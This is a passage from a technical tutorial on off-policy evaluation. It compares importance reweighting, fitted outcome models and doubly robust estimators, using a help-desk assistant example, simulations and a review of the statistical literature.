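Under the logging policy, x² averages 1 and is uncorrelated with x. The best-fitting line is therefore (a + c) + bx, and its height at d is a + c + bd. Under the target policy, x² averages 1 + d², so the true value is a + bd + c(1 + d²). The estimate is too low by

c × d²

With c = 0.1 and d = 3, the error is 0.9. If the noise variance is 1 and the log has 1,000 records, the line's estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the evaluator would report an interval of roughly ±0.2 around an estimate that is off by 0.9. A larger log would narrow the interval without reducing the error. The bound on the bias is about 12.7, far above the actual bias, because the line's errors are not concentrated where the weights are largest.

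The obvious remedy is to add an x² term to the model. This removes the bias and raises the variance to σ²(1 + d² + d⁴/2)/n, which is 50.5σ²/n at d = 3. An x³ term would raise it to 172σ²/n. Each further power adds the next term of the series

1 + d² + d⁴/2 + d⁶/6 + ...

This is the power series for exp(d²), the mean squared weight. As the polynomial becomes more flexible, its variance approaches the variance that noise causes in reweighting. The straight line avoids this rapid growth in variance only because it assumes there is no curvature, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on that assumption.

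### Fitting with or without weights

An evaluator who suspects misspecification can fit the model most closely where the target policy will use it. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, introduced this approach. For a least-squares fit, it means multiplying each record's squared error by its importance weight:

Σ w_i (y_i − f(z_i,x_i))²

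The weighted sum estimates the model's error under the target policy instead of its error on the logs. In the example with the curved relation, the weighted line fits best around x = d, and its average prediction for the target policy is correct in large samples. But the noise now contributes σ² exp(d²)/n to the variance, as it does in reweighting.

If the model is correct, weighting has no such benefit. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*, using an argument from Shimodaira. The true parameters give the best predictions for every input, so they are also best for every mix of inputs. Changing the mix with weights therefore only adds noise, without changing what the fit converges to.

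Shimodaira showed that when the model is correct and the sample is very large, the unweighted likelihood fit is at least as accurate as any weighted one. Ge and colleagues extend this to finite samples and to every possible method. They prove that, for models with a fixed number of parameters and under some regularity conditions, no method can improve on the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, even if the weights have no upper limit.

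Ge and colleagues also prove that in some misspecified cases the unweighted fit converges to the wrong answer, while the weighted fit converges to the best available model. Their guarantee for the weighted fit requires bounded weights. They argue that a correct model is an increasingly relevant assumption because today's large models can represent almost any relation. That argument has limits for policy evaluation, because the bias bound multiplies even a small error by the root mean squared weight. They also cite work showing that unweighted fitting is suboptimal for some flexible models without a fixed number of parameters.

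There are compromises between the two fits. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, consider raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the unweighted fit, 1 gives the fully weighted one, and values in between pull extreme weights towards 1. For the bell curves, this amounts to fitting the line as if the actions came from N(λd,1). The bias becomes c(1 − λ)²d². With c = 0.1, d = 3 and a noise variance of 1, the large-sample results are:

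| Power λ | Size of the bias | Variance from noise, times n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 122 |
| 1 | 0 | 8,103 |

With 1,000 records, the typical error is about 0.9 without weights and about 0.5 with λ = 0.5, including the extra variance from the curvature. Full weights would leave an effective sample size of less than one record.

The best power depends on how wrong the model is, which the evaluator doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit linear models with several powers and average them, using the data to choose the proportions. They prove that if the model is misspecified, the average predicts about as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of those fits. If the model is correct, the average settles close to the unweighted fit.

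Two other papers compare kinds of fit in more specific situations. *CANDOR* (2024) studies logs annotated with what would have happened under actions that nobody took. When these annotations are perfect, the unweighted model has the lower variance. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes weights from a condensed version of the inputs that keeps the relevant information. It gives a condition under which these weights lead to better predictions in large samples than weights on the original inputs, even if the model is misspecified. Bing's engineers got a similar gain by weighting on the advertisements that users saw.

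### Weights in deep networks

In large neural networks, the weights may have no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' classifications early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. The same happened when the researchers mislabelled 5% of the training images, and when they trained a language model to recognise paraphrases.

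Weights matter when a model can't fit every training label, because they determine where its errors fall. A network large enough to fit every label doesn't have this trade-off. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) supports this explanation with a mathematical analysis of how such networks train.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They object that relying on such methods makes the strength of the correction depend on a setting unrelated to the importance weights. Leaving out some of one class's training images did change the final network, so they suggest this as a possible alternative to weighting when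 data are plentiful.

Later work has mostly confirmed and refined these findings. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) replicated them on synthetic data and photographs. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines retraining only the last layer of a network when that layer has too few parameters to fit every record. In that setting, how the records are weighted matters again.

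Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weighting helps early in training. They trained a network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights ends at the same solution.

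All these experiments weighted classes of images or text, not logged actions, so they are only indirect evidence about policy evaluation. Logged outcomes are also noisy, and an evaluator would normally regularise the network or stop training before it memorised them. The importance weights can then still have an effect, but its size depends on when training stops and how strong the regularisation is. An evaluator who trains a network with importance weights should therefore check that they have changed its predictions for the target policy's actions.

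### Weighting means fitting again

Importance weights contain psi, so a weighted model is specific to one target policy. On the help desk, a fit weighted for always answering gives every escalated request zero weight. The regression with a common effect then gets both answer rates right, and with them the correct value of 0.65, but it can't evaluate a policy of always escalating. That requires new weights and a new fit, which Rezende and colleagues wanted to avoid by using a conditional model.

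The unweighted fit, by contrast, ignores the target policy. As Dudík and colleagues point out, it may therefore be most accurate for cases that don't matter and inaccurate for those that do. For this reason, Farajtabar and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the target policy, or at least the range of likely ones, before fitting the model. If the evaluator knows neither, they suggest that giving equal importance to all contexts and actions may be the most reasonable choice. An evaluator with hundreds of candidate policies can use one unweighted fit to narrow them down, then refit with weights for the few that remain.

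### Checking for extrapolation

A conditional model produces an estimate even when the target policy differs greatly from the logging policy, so the evaluator has to check for extrapolation separately. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* notes that a misspecified regression is especially prone to bias when each action appears in only a limited range of contexts. The simplest check is to calculate the importance weights. The evaluator can report how much of the target policy's probability falls on actions that were rare under the logging policy. For the policy that always answers, half of the probability falls on actions with a logging probability of 10%.

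It also helps to measure the model's errors separately for held-out records with large weights. In the original help-desk log, the regression with a common effect predicts a 58% success rate for the 50 answered hard requests, but only 40% succeeded. The standard error of the observed rate is 7 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The weighted average of all the prediction errors estimates the bias itself:

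(1/n) Σ w_i (f(z_i,x_i) − y_i)

For the regression this is 0.08 on average, which equals the bias of the estimate. With 1,000 test records its standard error is 0.04, just small enough for the test to detect the bias. If the assistant had answered only 1% of hard requests, the bias would be 0.18 but the standard error would be 0.14. The test is least able to detect bias when the policies differ most, which is also when extrapolation is most dangerous.

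The evaluator can also fit several models and compare their estimates for the target policy. In the curved example with d = 3, the estimates from a line and a quadratic differ by 0.9 on average. With 1,000 records, the standard error of that difference is about 0.2, so the evaluator could detect the line's error. With 100 records, it is over 0.6, and the difference could easily be chance. If models that fit the logs equally well give very different estimates, the answer depends on the choice of model, and the evaluator should report the range. Agreement is less informative, since all the models may share the same wrong assumption.

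The evaluator can also test how well the model extrapolates by holding out the logged records whose actions are most typical of the target policy, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting the held-out outcomes. Large errors are a clear warning, but small errors are only mildly reassuring if the target policy requires extrapolating further than the test did.

Some models automatically rely less on the data where the importance weight is high. Liu and colleagues' regression combines what the data suggest with a default prediction, such as the midpoint of the possible outcomes. It weights the data in proportion to p(x|z)/psi(x|z), the inverse of the importance weight. Suppose the data count nine times as much as the default when the two policies agree. For answers to hard requests, where the importance weight is 10, the data count only 0.9 times as much as the default, so more than half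 of the prediction comes from the default. The model's stated uncertainty is also greater for these answers.

*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in 360 combinations of data and policies in which only the policy changed. The approach beat the standard methods in over 90% of them. However, the ratio contains psi, so each target policy requires a new fit. When the target and logging policies differ greatly, the estimate depends mostly on the default, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with other plausible defaults. If the logging policy never took an action in some context, the data don't affect the prediction for that action in that context, and changing the default from the lowest possible outcome to the highest gives the same range as Manski's bounds.

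## Choosing between weights and a model

How much an evaluator can gain by using a model instead of weights depends on where the noise in the reweighted estimate comes from.

### How much of the variance a model can remove

Write r(z,x) for the average outcome E[y|z,x], and σ²(z,x) for the variance of individual outcomes around that average. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, use a formula that splits the variance into three parts. For plain reweighting it becomes

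n × Var(estimate) = E_p[w²σ²] + Var_z(E_psi[r|z]) + E_z[Var_x(w r)]

The first term is outcome noise: the same kind of request, handled in the same way, sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The next reflects the mix of contexts, since a log may contain more easy requests than usual. The last reflects the logging policy's choice of actions, such as 60 answers to hard requests where 50 were expected. For the policy of always answering, the terms are:

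| Source of variance | 10% of hard requests answered | 1% of hard requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | 1.25 | 12.05 |
| Mix of contexts | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Choice of actions | 0.77 | 7.97 |
| Total | 2.08 | 20.08 |
| Standard error with 1,000 requests | 0.046 | 0.142 |
| Standard error without the choice of actions | 0.036 | 0.110 |

Fitting a separate success rate for each combination of request and action removes only the variance due to the choice of actions. The first two terms form the efficiency bound. Wang and colleagues explain that this is the lowest variance possible in large samples when the evaluator can eventually learn r(z,x) but assumes nothing more about it. In both columns, fitting the rates takes about 60% as many records as reweighting for the same precision.

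Even a very crude model can achieve most of this gain. The baseline of 0.41 from the discussion of self-normalisation is equivalent to a model that predicts the same success rate for every request, and it removes 0.75 of the 0.77 in the first column.

Larger reductions in the standard error have to come from reducing the effect of outcome noise, which requires an assumption that lets us use data from some cases to estimate results for others. With the 1% logging policy, the regression that assumes answering has the same effect across cases lowers the standard error from 0.110 to 0.034, but it has a bias of 0.18.

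### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Two papers compare the methods' worst-case performance, and their results appear to conflict. Both use the minimax risk as a benchmark, which is the smallest mean squared error that any method can guarantee over a whole class of problems.

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, begin with K possible actions and no context. They compare reweighting with a simple regression that averages the outcomes of each action, then weights those averages by the target policy's action probabilities. The regression's error is always within a constant factor of the minimax risk, where the constant depends on K, and the error matches the minimax risk in large samples. Reweighting's error can be arbitrarily many times larger.

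The gap is widest when outcomes have little noise. If every request succeeded whatever the assistant did, every policy would have a value of 1, and the action averages would give exactly that value once each action had appeared. The reweighted estimate would equal the mean weight, which has a standard error of 0.07 in the original help-desk log. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, ten actions have average outcomes from 0.1 to 1, the noise variance is only 0.01, and the target policy favours the better actions. When the logging policy chooses uniformly, their formulas give a mean squared error of 0.36/n for reweighting and, in large samples, 0.013/n for the action averages, so reweighting needs about 28 times as much data to be equally accurate.

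The regression, however, needs records of every action. If there are 1,000 actions and 500 records, both policies choose uniformly, and every outcome is 1, then every weight is 1 and reweighting gives exactly 1. But about 61% of the actions are missing from the log, and the regression counts each of them as zero, so its estimate is about 0.39. Li and colleagues prove that this regression cannot avoid some loss proportional to K. They also point out that the problem is easy to detect, because the evaluator can list the missing actions.

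Wang and colleagues study contexts described by many continuous features, so that no context occurs twice. They assume that the evaluator has no trustworthy model of the outcome. In this setting, once the log is large enough, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below

(E_p[w²σ²] + E_p[w²R²]) / 700n

where R is the highest average outcome possible for each context and action. The error of plain reweighting is at most 700 times this bound, so reweighting is optimal up to a constant.

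The proof shows why a model can't help. Suppose a separate coin flip has fixed the result of every action in every context at either 0 or R. The outcomes then have no noise, and a perfect model would predict all of them. But if no context repeats, the log looks exactly like one with random outcomes, and it contains no information about the results of missing contexts and actions. This variation is therefore as bad for the evaluator as noise, even though a model could remove it in principle.

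The two results agree once we account for how often each combination of context and action repeats. Wang and colleagues show that the extra term, E_p[w²R²], counts only combinations too rare to appear repeatedly in a log of n records. If every combination appears often, the term vanishes and the bound matches the one for K actions. Li and colleagues extend their result to a finite number of contexts, but their factor then grows with the number of both contexts and actions.

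On the help desk, the better method depends on how the requests are described. With the labels "routine" and "hard", there are only four combinations of label and action, and the fitted success rates beat reweighting. If z is the full text of each request, every combination appears at most once, so a table of averages has no entry for answering any of the 500 escalated requests. Counting the missing entries as zero gives an estimate of 0.425 for always answering. The reweighted estimate is still 0.65, with the same standard error of 0.046, because it uses only the recorded probability and the outcome.

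A factor of 700 is large enough that one method can still beat another on a particular problem, and a model with the wrong form may do better than reweighting when data are scarce. With the original logging policy, the regression with a common effect has a lower mean squared error than reweighting up to about 200 records, despite its bias. With the 1% policy, its error is lower up to about 600 records. Wang and colleagues found the same reversal on one of their test data sets, where a fitted model did well at first but reweighting overtook it as the log grew. On another data set, the model did poorly.

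### Why estimated propensities can beat the true ones

Averaging by action is itself a form of reweighting. Suppose there is no context, and action x appears n(x) times among n records with an average outcome of ȳ(x). The evaluator estimates the logging probability as n(x)/n. The reweighted estimate is then

(1/n) Σ_i psi(x_i) y_i / (n(x_i)/n) = Σ_x psi(x) ȳ(x)

since the n(x) records of each action add up to n(x) ȳ(x), and the counts cancel. Li and colleagues use this identity to show that their two methods differ only in the probabilities they divide by. The one that divides by the true probabilities is usually the less accurate.

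The reason is that estimated probabilities describe what the logging policy did in this log, while true ones describe what it does on average. The estimated ones therefore correct for chance variation, such as the ten extra answers to hard requests. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the same data often gave lower errors than either the true ones or ones estimated from a separate data set. A separate data set contains different chance variation, so it can't correct for the variation in this one.

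Learning the probabilities more accurately can therefore make the estimate worse. An evaluator might have a million extra records of actions without outcomes and use them to estimate the probabilities. With enough such records, the estimated probabilities become the true ones, and the extra precision from estimating them is lost. Li and colleagues tried adding such records in preliminary simulations and advise against it.

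Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, show that the estimated probabilities act as an implicit conditional model whose predictions are the averages in the log. They also prove that, even if the logging policy ignores the context, estimating its probabilities separately for each context lowers the large-sample error, unless the context has no effect on the outcome.

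Suppose the assistant had tossed a fair coin for every request. For the policy of always answering, with 1,000 requests, the standard errors would be:

| Logging probability used | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The true value, 0.5 | 0.030 |
| The share of all requests answered | 0.021 |
| The share answered within each type of request | 0.020 |

Weights based on estimated probabilities are biased in small samples. Most logs of 100 requests from the 1% logging policy contain no answered hard request, and both kinds of weight then give about 0.45. With the true probabilities, the estimates from the remaining logs are high enough to make the average correct, but with estimated probabilities they are lower, and the average is only 0.53. The advantage of estimated probabilities in large samples also depends on whether the evaluator's model of the logging policy can represent the true policy. Simple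 counts can do so when there are few types of context, but a regression on hundreds of features may not.

The logging policy's true probabilities are therefore still worth recording. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with bounded outcomes and no context, the worst-case mean squared error can be larger without them by a factor of about s, the number of actions the target policy may take, apart from a logarithmic term. Action averages come close to the best that an evaluator can do without the probabilities. The factor of s arises when some actions are so rare that they may be missing from the log. If every action has a probability of at least about log(k)/n, where k is the number of actions and n is the number of records, the averages do well without knowing the logging policy. For 100 actions and 1,000 records, this minimum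 is about 0.5%.

### The weights hidden in a linear regression

The link between averages and weights extends to any linear regression. Describe each record by a list of features φ(z,x), such as the type of request and whether the assistant answered it. Let φ_psi be the average of those features under the target policy, and let G be the average of φφᵀ over the log. The regression's estimate of the target policy's value is then

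estimate = (1/n) Σ_i ω_i y_i, with ω_i = φ_psiᵀ G⁻¹ φ(z_i,x_i)

So the estimate is a weighted average of the logged outcomes, with implied weights ω_i. If every combination of context and action has its own feature, these weights equal the importance weights computed from estimated probabilities. Li and colleagues describe this case for actions without context.

With fewer features, the implied weights differ from the importance weights, and the differences show where the regression extrapolates. For the original help-desk log and the regression with a common effect, they are:

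| Request and action | Number logged | Importance weight | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, answered | 450 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| Routine, escalated | 50 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Hard, answered | 50 | 10 | 6.00 |
| Hard, escalated | 450 | 0 | 0.44 |

The implied weights add up to 500 for routine requests, 500 for hard ones and 1,000 for answered ones, as they should for a policy that answers everything. But the 50 answers to hard requests have a total weight of only 300. The other 200 comes from hard requests that were escalated, which the regression adjusts by the difference in success rate between routine answers and routine escalations. This adjustment assumes that answering instead of escalating changes the success rate by the same amount for both kinds of request. Applied to the logged successes, the weights give 630 − 160 + 120 + 140 = 730 successes per 1,000 requests, which matches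 the regression's estimate of 0.73.

Negative weights are a clear sign of extrapolation. Here, escalated routine requests have negative weights, so each additional success among them would lower the estimated value of always answering. Importance weighting can't do this because its weights are never negative.

The implied weights are also more even than the importance weights, with a mean square of 3.8 instead of 5.6, which makes the regression more precise. With the 1% logging policy, an answered hard request has an implied weight of 11.8 instead of 100. The log contains five such requests, which together count as 59, although the target policy would answer 500 hard requests.

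An evaluator can compute a linear model's implied weights before looking at any outcomes, because they depend only on contexts and actions. Computing them is a useful check on the model, since it shows which records the estimate depends on. Most neural networks and other flexible models have no such fixed weights.

### Robins and Ritov: ignoring known propensities

Averages of a fitted model's predictions don't use the logging probabilities, and are often more accurate as a result. But in 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov showed that when contexts are complicated, ignoring known probabilities can make a good estimate impossible.

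Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, set out the argument. The likelihood of a log, the probability of the data under a given set of assumptions, is a product:

likelihood = Π p(z_i) × Π p(y_i|z_i,x_i) × Π p(x_i|z_i)

The target policy's value depends on the contexts and the outcome rates. If the logging probabilities p(x|z) are known, their product in the likelihood is a fixed number and doesn't affect which outcome rates fit the data best. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the same estimate whatever those probabilities were. A Bayesian analysis, which uses the data to update a prior distribution over the unknowns, also gives the same estimate whatever they were, provided the prior treats outcome rates and logging probabilities as independent.

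Robins and Ritov proved that no method that ignores the logging probabilities is uniformly consistent in this setting. This means no sample size guarantees that such a method will be accurate for every possible pattern of outcome rates. Reweighting with the known probabilities does have such a guarantee.

Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, turn the proof into a simulation. Each person has a context between 0 and 1. The simulation divides that range into 100 times as many bins as there are people in the sample and numbers the bins in order. The treatment has no effect, but the chances of treatment and of a good outcome are both 0.9 in odd bins and both 0.1 in even bins.

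With 1,000 people and 100,000 bins, hardly any two people share a bin, so a fitted model picks up no pattern along the range. Treated people come mostly from the odd bins, and 82% of them have a good outcome, compared with 18% of untreated people. A model that smooths over neighbouring contexts therefore estimates that treatment raises the success rate by 64 percentage points. Reweighting divides each treated success by that person's known probability of being treated, and correctly gives a 50% success rate for treating everyone, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

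A larger sample would reveal this particular pattern, but for every sample size there is a finer pattern that it would miss. The known probabilities also give a confidence interval that is valid for any pattern. If every probability of treatment is at least δ, and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a 95% interval is

estimate ± √(log(40) / (2nδ²))

For δ = 0.1, the guaranteed interval is ±0.43 with 1,000 records and ±0.14 with 10,000. The usual approximation gives a much narrower interval, ±0.05 with 1,000 records, but without the guarantee.

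Real outcomes rarely alternate between adjacent bins, and it is fair to object that an adversary designed this example. The error doesn't require such a strange pattern, however. If a model can't learn how outcomes vary with context, and predicts the average outcome of the treated for everyone, its error is

Cov(r, p) / E[p]

where r is the success rate under treatment and p the probability of treatment. In the simulation, this is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. Any unmodelled correlation between the two causes some error, and in logs from a working system there is good reason to expect one, because engineers design logging policies to choose actions where they succeed. Aronow and colleagues make a similar point about recommender systems, which have many inputs and may assign very different probabilities to similar users. They urge companies to record the details of how their systems assign actions.

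Aronow and colleagues compared eleven estimators in three simulations, including two with smooth relations between context, treatment and outcome. The estimators that used the true probabilities had clearly lower errors at every sample size. In some cases, the true probabilities also worked better than estimated ones, the opposite of the result for a few types of request. The researchers attribute this to bias in the estimated probabilities, which came from models that could not fit the pattern.

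### Bayesian replies

One Bayesian reply is that the fault lies in the prior, not the method. If outcome rates and treatment probabilities were independent across 100,000 bins, their correlation would almost never exceed 0.01 in absolute value, so the prior makes the perfect correlation in the simulation almost impossible. An analyst who believes the prior can ignore the treatment probabilities, but anyone else should choose a prior that lets the outcome rate depend on them.

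This works well in the example. The analyst splits the treated people by their recorded probability and finds success rates of 90% in one group and 10% in the other. Each group contains half of all people, so the estimate for treating everyone is 50%. A vaguer prior that merely let individual success rates vary around an unknown average would not be enough. The estimate would still converge to 82%, because that prior implies that the treated people are typical.

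Robins later proposed a compromise along these lines. As Richardson and Rotnitzky describe it, the Bayesian sees only a chosen summary of the context, one that depends on the known treatment probability. The analysis can then represent honest beliefs and still perform well over repeated samples.

Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, accepts that Bayesian methods can imitate good estimators, but objects that the priors which succeed no longer represent what anyone believed beforehand. Analysts choose these priors because they know which estimator performs well, and they may need a different prior for each question about the same data. Ritov also proves that if any reliable estimator exists, every Bayesian analysis is reliable for the cases to which its own prior assigns high probability. With thousands of unknowns this guarantee is weak, because two priors that look almost the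 same can assign high probability to entirely different cases.

In an example from Ritov, an analyst wants to estimate a weighted sum of many small quantities, each measured with noise. A Bayesian who pulls each measurement towards a prior guess improves the individual estimates, but the small biases add up in the sum, while the noise partly cancels. Suppose 10,000 contexts each have a true success rate of 0.6 and one observed outcome, and a model pulls each prediction nine tenths of the way towards 0.5. The average prediction is 0.51, whereas the plain average of the outcomes is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.005. Regularised machine-learning models also pull predictions towards a default, so a model tuned to predict single outcomes may be poor at estimating a policy's value.

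An evaluator can use the recorded probabilities without settling the philosophical question, for example by adding them to the model as an input or by correcting the model's errors with importance weights.

### A decision table

Five questions cover most of the choice between the two methods.

| Question | Reweighting is the better choice if | A conditional model is the better choice if |
|---|---|---|
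| How many policies are there? | There are few, or only their average outcomes matter | There are many, and the evaluator needs the whole distribution of outcomes for each |
| Are the propensities trustworthy? | The system recorded them when it made each decision | They are missing or unreliable, but the context is complete |
| How good is the overlap? | The effective sample size is large enough for the precision required | It is too small, and a tested assumption links rare actions to common ones |
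| Do contexts repeat? | Most combinations of context and action appear once or never | Every combination that matters appears many times |
| Is the structure of the outcome known? | No model has earned any trust | Knowledge of the system, or tests on held-out actions, support a particular form |

Accurate propensities matter most when weights are large. If the assistant answers hard requests with probability 10% but the log records this probability as 8%, each of those answers gets a weight of 12.5 instead of 10, and the estimate for always answering rises from 0.65 to 0.70. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the resulting error in the estimate in terms of the relative error in the probabilities, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of successive decisions.

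The answers can also favor different methods. With the 1% logging policy, the propensities are exact but the overlap is poor. The four combinations repeat, though one of them has only five records. Separate success rates are the best choice there, but their standard error of 0.110 is too large to show whether always answering would be worse than the current policy. The evaluator would need about 5,800 requests to match the precision of reweighting 1,000 requests from the original policy. An evaluator who can't collect more data and has no reason to trust a stronger assumption should report a wide interval.

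## Combining the model with the weights

An evaluator can also use both methods at once. The weighted average of a conditional model's errors on the logs estimates the model's bias, so the evaluator can subtract it from the model's estimate. The result is the doubly robust estimate:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_x psi(x|z_i) f(z_i,x) + w_i (y_i − f(z_i,x_i)) ]

The first term inside the brackets is the conditional-model estimate. The second reweights the model's errors instead of the outcomes. If f predicts zero everywhere, the formula reduces to plain reweighting. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace this correction to the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who proposed it in 1976 for surveys whose design fixed the response probabilities.

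### Why one correct ingredient is enough

If the weights are right, the combined estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Reweighting turns an average over the logs into an average under the target policy, so the correction has an expected value of E_psi[y] − E_psi[f]. The model's own estimate has an expected value of E_psi[f]. Adding the two cancels E_psi[f] and leaves E_psi[y], the value of the target policy.

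Now suppose the model is right and the weights are wrong. For every combination of context and action, the outcomes average f(z,x), so the errors y − f average zero. Multiplying the errors for each combination by a wrong weight leaves their average at zero. That leaves only the model's estimate, which is correct.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, work out what happens when both are wrong. Write p̂(x|z) for the logging probability the evaluator uses and Δ(z,x) for the model's error, as before. For a model fixed in advance,

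bias = E_psi[(1 − p(x|z)/p̂(x|z)) × Δ(z,x)]

The formula multiplies the two errors, so the bias is zero wherever either error is zero, and small when both are small. When the help-desk log records a probability of 8% for answers to hard requests instead of the true 10%, plain reweighting gives 0.70 for always answering, and the regression with a common effect gives 0.73. Combining them gives 0.63, which is closer to the true 0.65 than either alone. With a worse model, the product can be as large as the error of reweighting alone. If the model predicts 0.85 for every answer, the combined estimate is 0.59, slightly further from the truth than plain reweighting.

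### The help desk with a crude model

The model that predicts 0.85 for every answer overestimates the value of always answering by 0.20. The correction applies the correct weights to the model's errors on the original log. The 450 routine answers produced 405 successes, 22.5 more than the predicted 382.5, and multiplying that excess by the weight of 1.11 gives 25. The 50 hard answers produced 20 successes, 22.5 fewer than the predicted 42.5, and multiplying that shortfall by the weight of 10 gives 225. The correction is (25 − 225)/1,000 = −0.20, so the combined estimate is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65.

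The estimate is unbiased, but it is no more precise than reweighting. The table shows the standard error for several fixed sets of predictions, with 1,000 requests in each case. The combined estimate averages 0.65 in every row.

| Predicted success rate of an answer | Model's estimate alone | Standard error, 10% of hard requests answered | Standard error, 1% answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain reweighting) | 0 | 0.046 | 0.142 |
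| 0.85 for every request | 0.85 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| 0.65 for every request | 0.65 | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| 0.88 for routine, 0.58 for hard | 0.73 | 0.038 | 0.117 |
| 0.9 for routine, 0.4 for hard (exact) | 0.65 | 0.036 | 0.110 |

A prediction of 0.85 does slightly worse than a prediction of zero because the hard answers have the largest weights. Their true success rate is 0.4, so 0.85 is off by 0.45 and zero by only 0.40.

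The last row shows the method's limit. Even an exact model can't predict which individual requests will succeed, and the formula multiplies that remaining noise by the weights. Dudík and colleagues show that this part of the variance disappears only if the context and action fully determine the outcome. The combination corrects the model's bias, but its variance still depends on the weights. Taufiq adds that this problem gets worse as the numbers of possible actions and contexts grow.

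When the weights are moderate, even a poor model is worth including. A linear model did badly on its own on the nine classification data sets described earlier, but Dudík and colleagues found that adding it to reweighting lowered the error without introducing bias. The improvement was larger when they used the estimates to train new policies.

### When both models are slightly wrong

Kang and Schafer tested a harder case, in which the evaluator has to estimate the logging probabilities and both models are slightly wrong. They simulated a population whose average outcome is 210 and hid about half of the outcomes. Estimating the average is the same problem as evaluating a policy that always takes one action, using data from a logging policy that took it about half the time.

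Four hidden variables determined both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The analyst saw only distorted versions of them and fitted a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the probabilities. Both models looked respectable. In one sample of 200, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, and each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 records each, the results were:

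| Method | Bias | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Self-normalised reweighting | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Standard doubly robust formula | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Regression fitted with inverse-probability weights | −2.99 | 3.33 | 2.98 |
| Regression with probability groups as extra inputs | −1.49 | 2.10 | 1.56 |

The last three methods are doubly robust. The standard formula's worst errors came from a few enormous weights, but its median error was also the largest in the table. Its root mean squared error was only 13 with 200 records, so more data made it worse. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one". The formula worked well when either model was correct, with errors of 1.75 or less at 1,000 records.

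Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, replied that the example illustrated the effects of extreme weights more than those of double robustness. In one simulated sample, a single record had a true inverse probability of 38.7, which the wrong logistic model estimated as 17,068. The doubly robust estimate for that sample was −2,213, while regression gave 206. They had warned about such weights in earlier papers, and they argued that the regression had succeeded through luck or "cherry-picking".

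To support this, they ran the simulation again but hid the other half of the outcomes. With 1,000 records and both models wrong, regression had a mean squared error of 26.6, compared with 8.9 to 11.5 for the five doubly robust methods they tried. Plain reweighting, which had done terribly in the original simulation, had the lowest error, 6.4.

In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied choosing the example to favour regression. They had modelled it on a study of dieting among adolescents, had fixed the criteria beforehand and had expected doubly robust methods to win. They explained that regression did well because its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and these errors nearly cancelled in the average. The errors followed a similar pattern whether or not the outcome was observed, so the estimated probabilities could do little to correct them.

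The two simulations together show that the better method depends on details that the evaluator can't see. Robins and colleagues accept this when the weights are highly variable and recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator fits several logging models and several outcome models and calculates the doubly robust estimate for every pair. If one of the logging models is correct, all the estimates that use it should agree, apart from sampling error, whichever outcome model they use. The same holds for a correct outcome model.

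They also prefer methods whose estimates can't leave the possible range of outcomes. One such method uses inverse-probability weights to fit the regression itself. If the regression includes a constant, the weighted errors sum to zero, so the correction term is zero and no single record can push the estimate to −2,213. If the model is only a constant, the weighted fit is the self-normalised estimate.

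If the system recorded its true probabilities, the evaluator avoids the errors that turned 38.7 into 17,068. The true weights can still be large, and the remaining methods address that problem.

### Switching to the model where the weights are large

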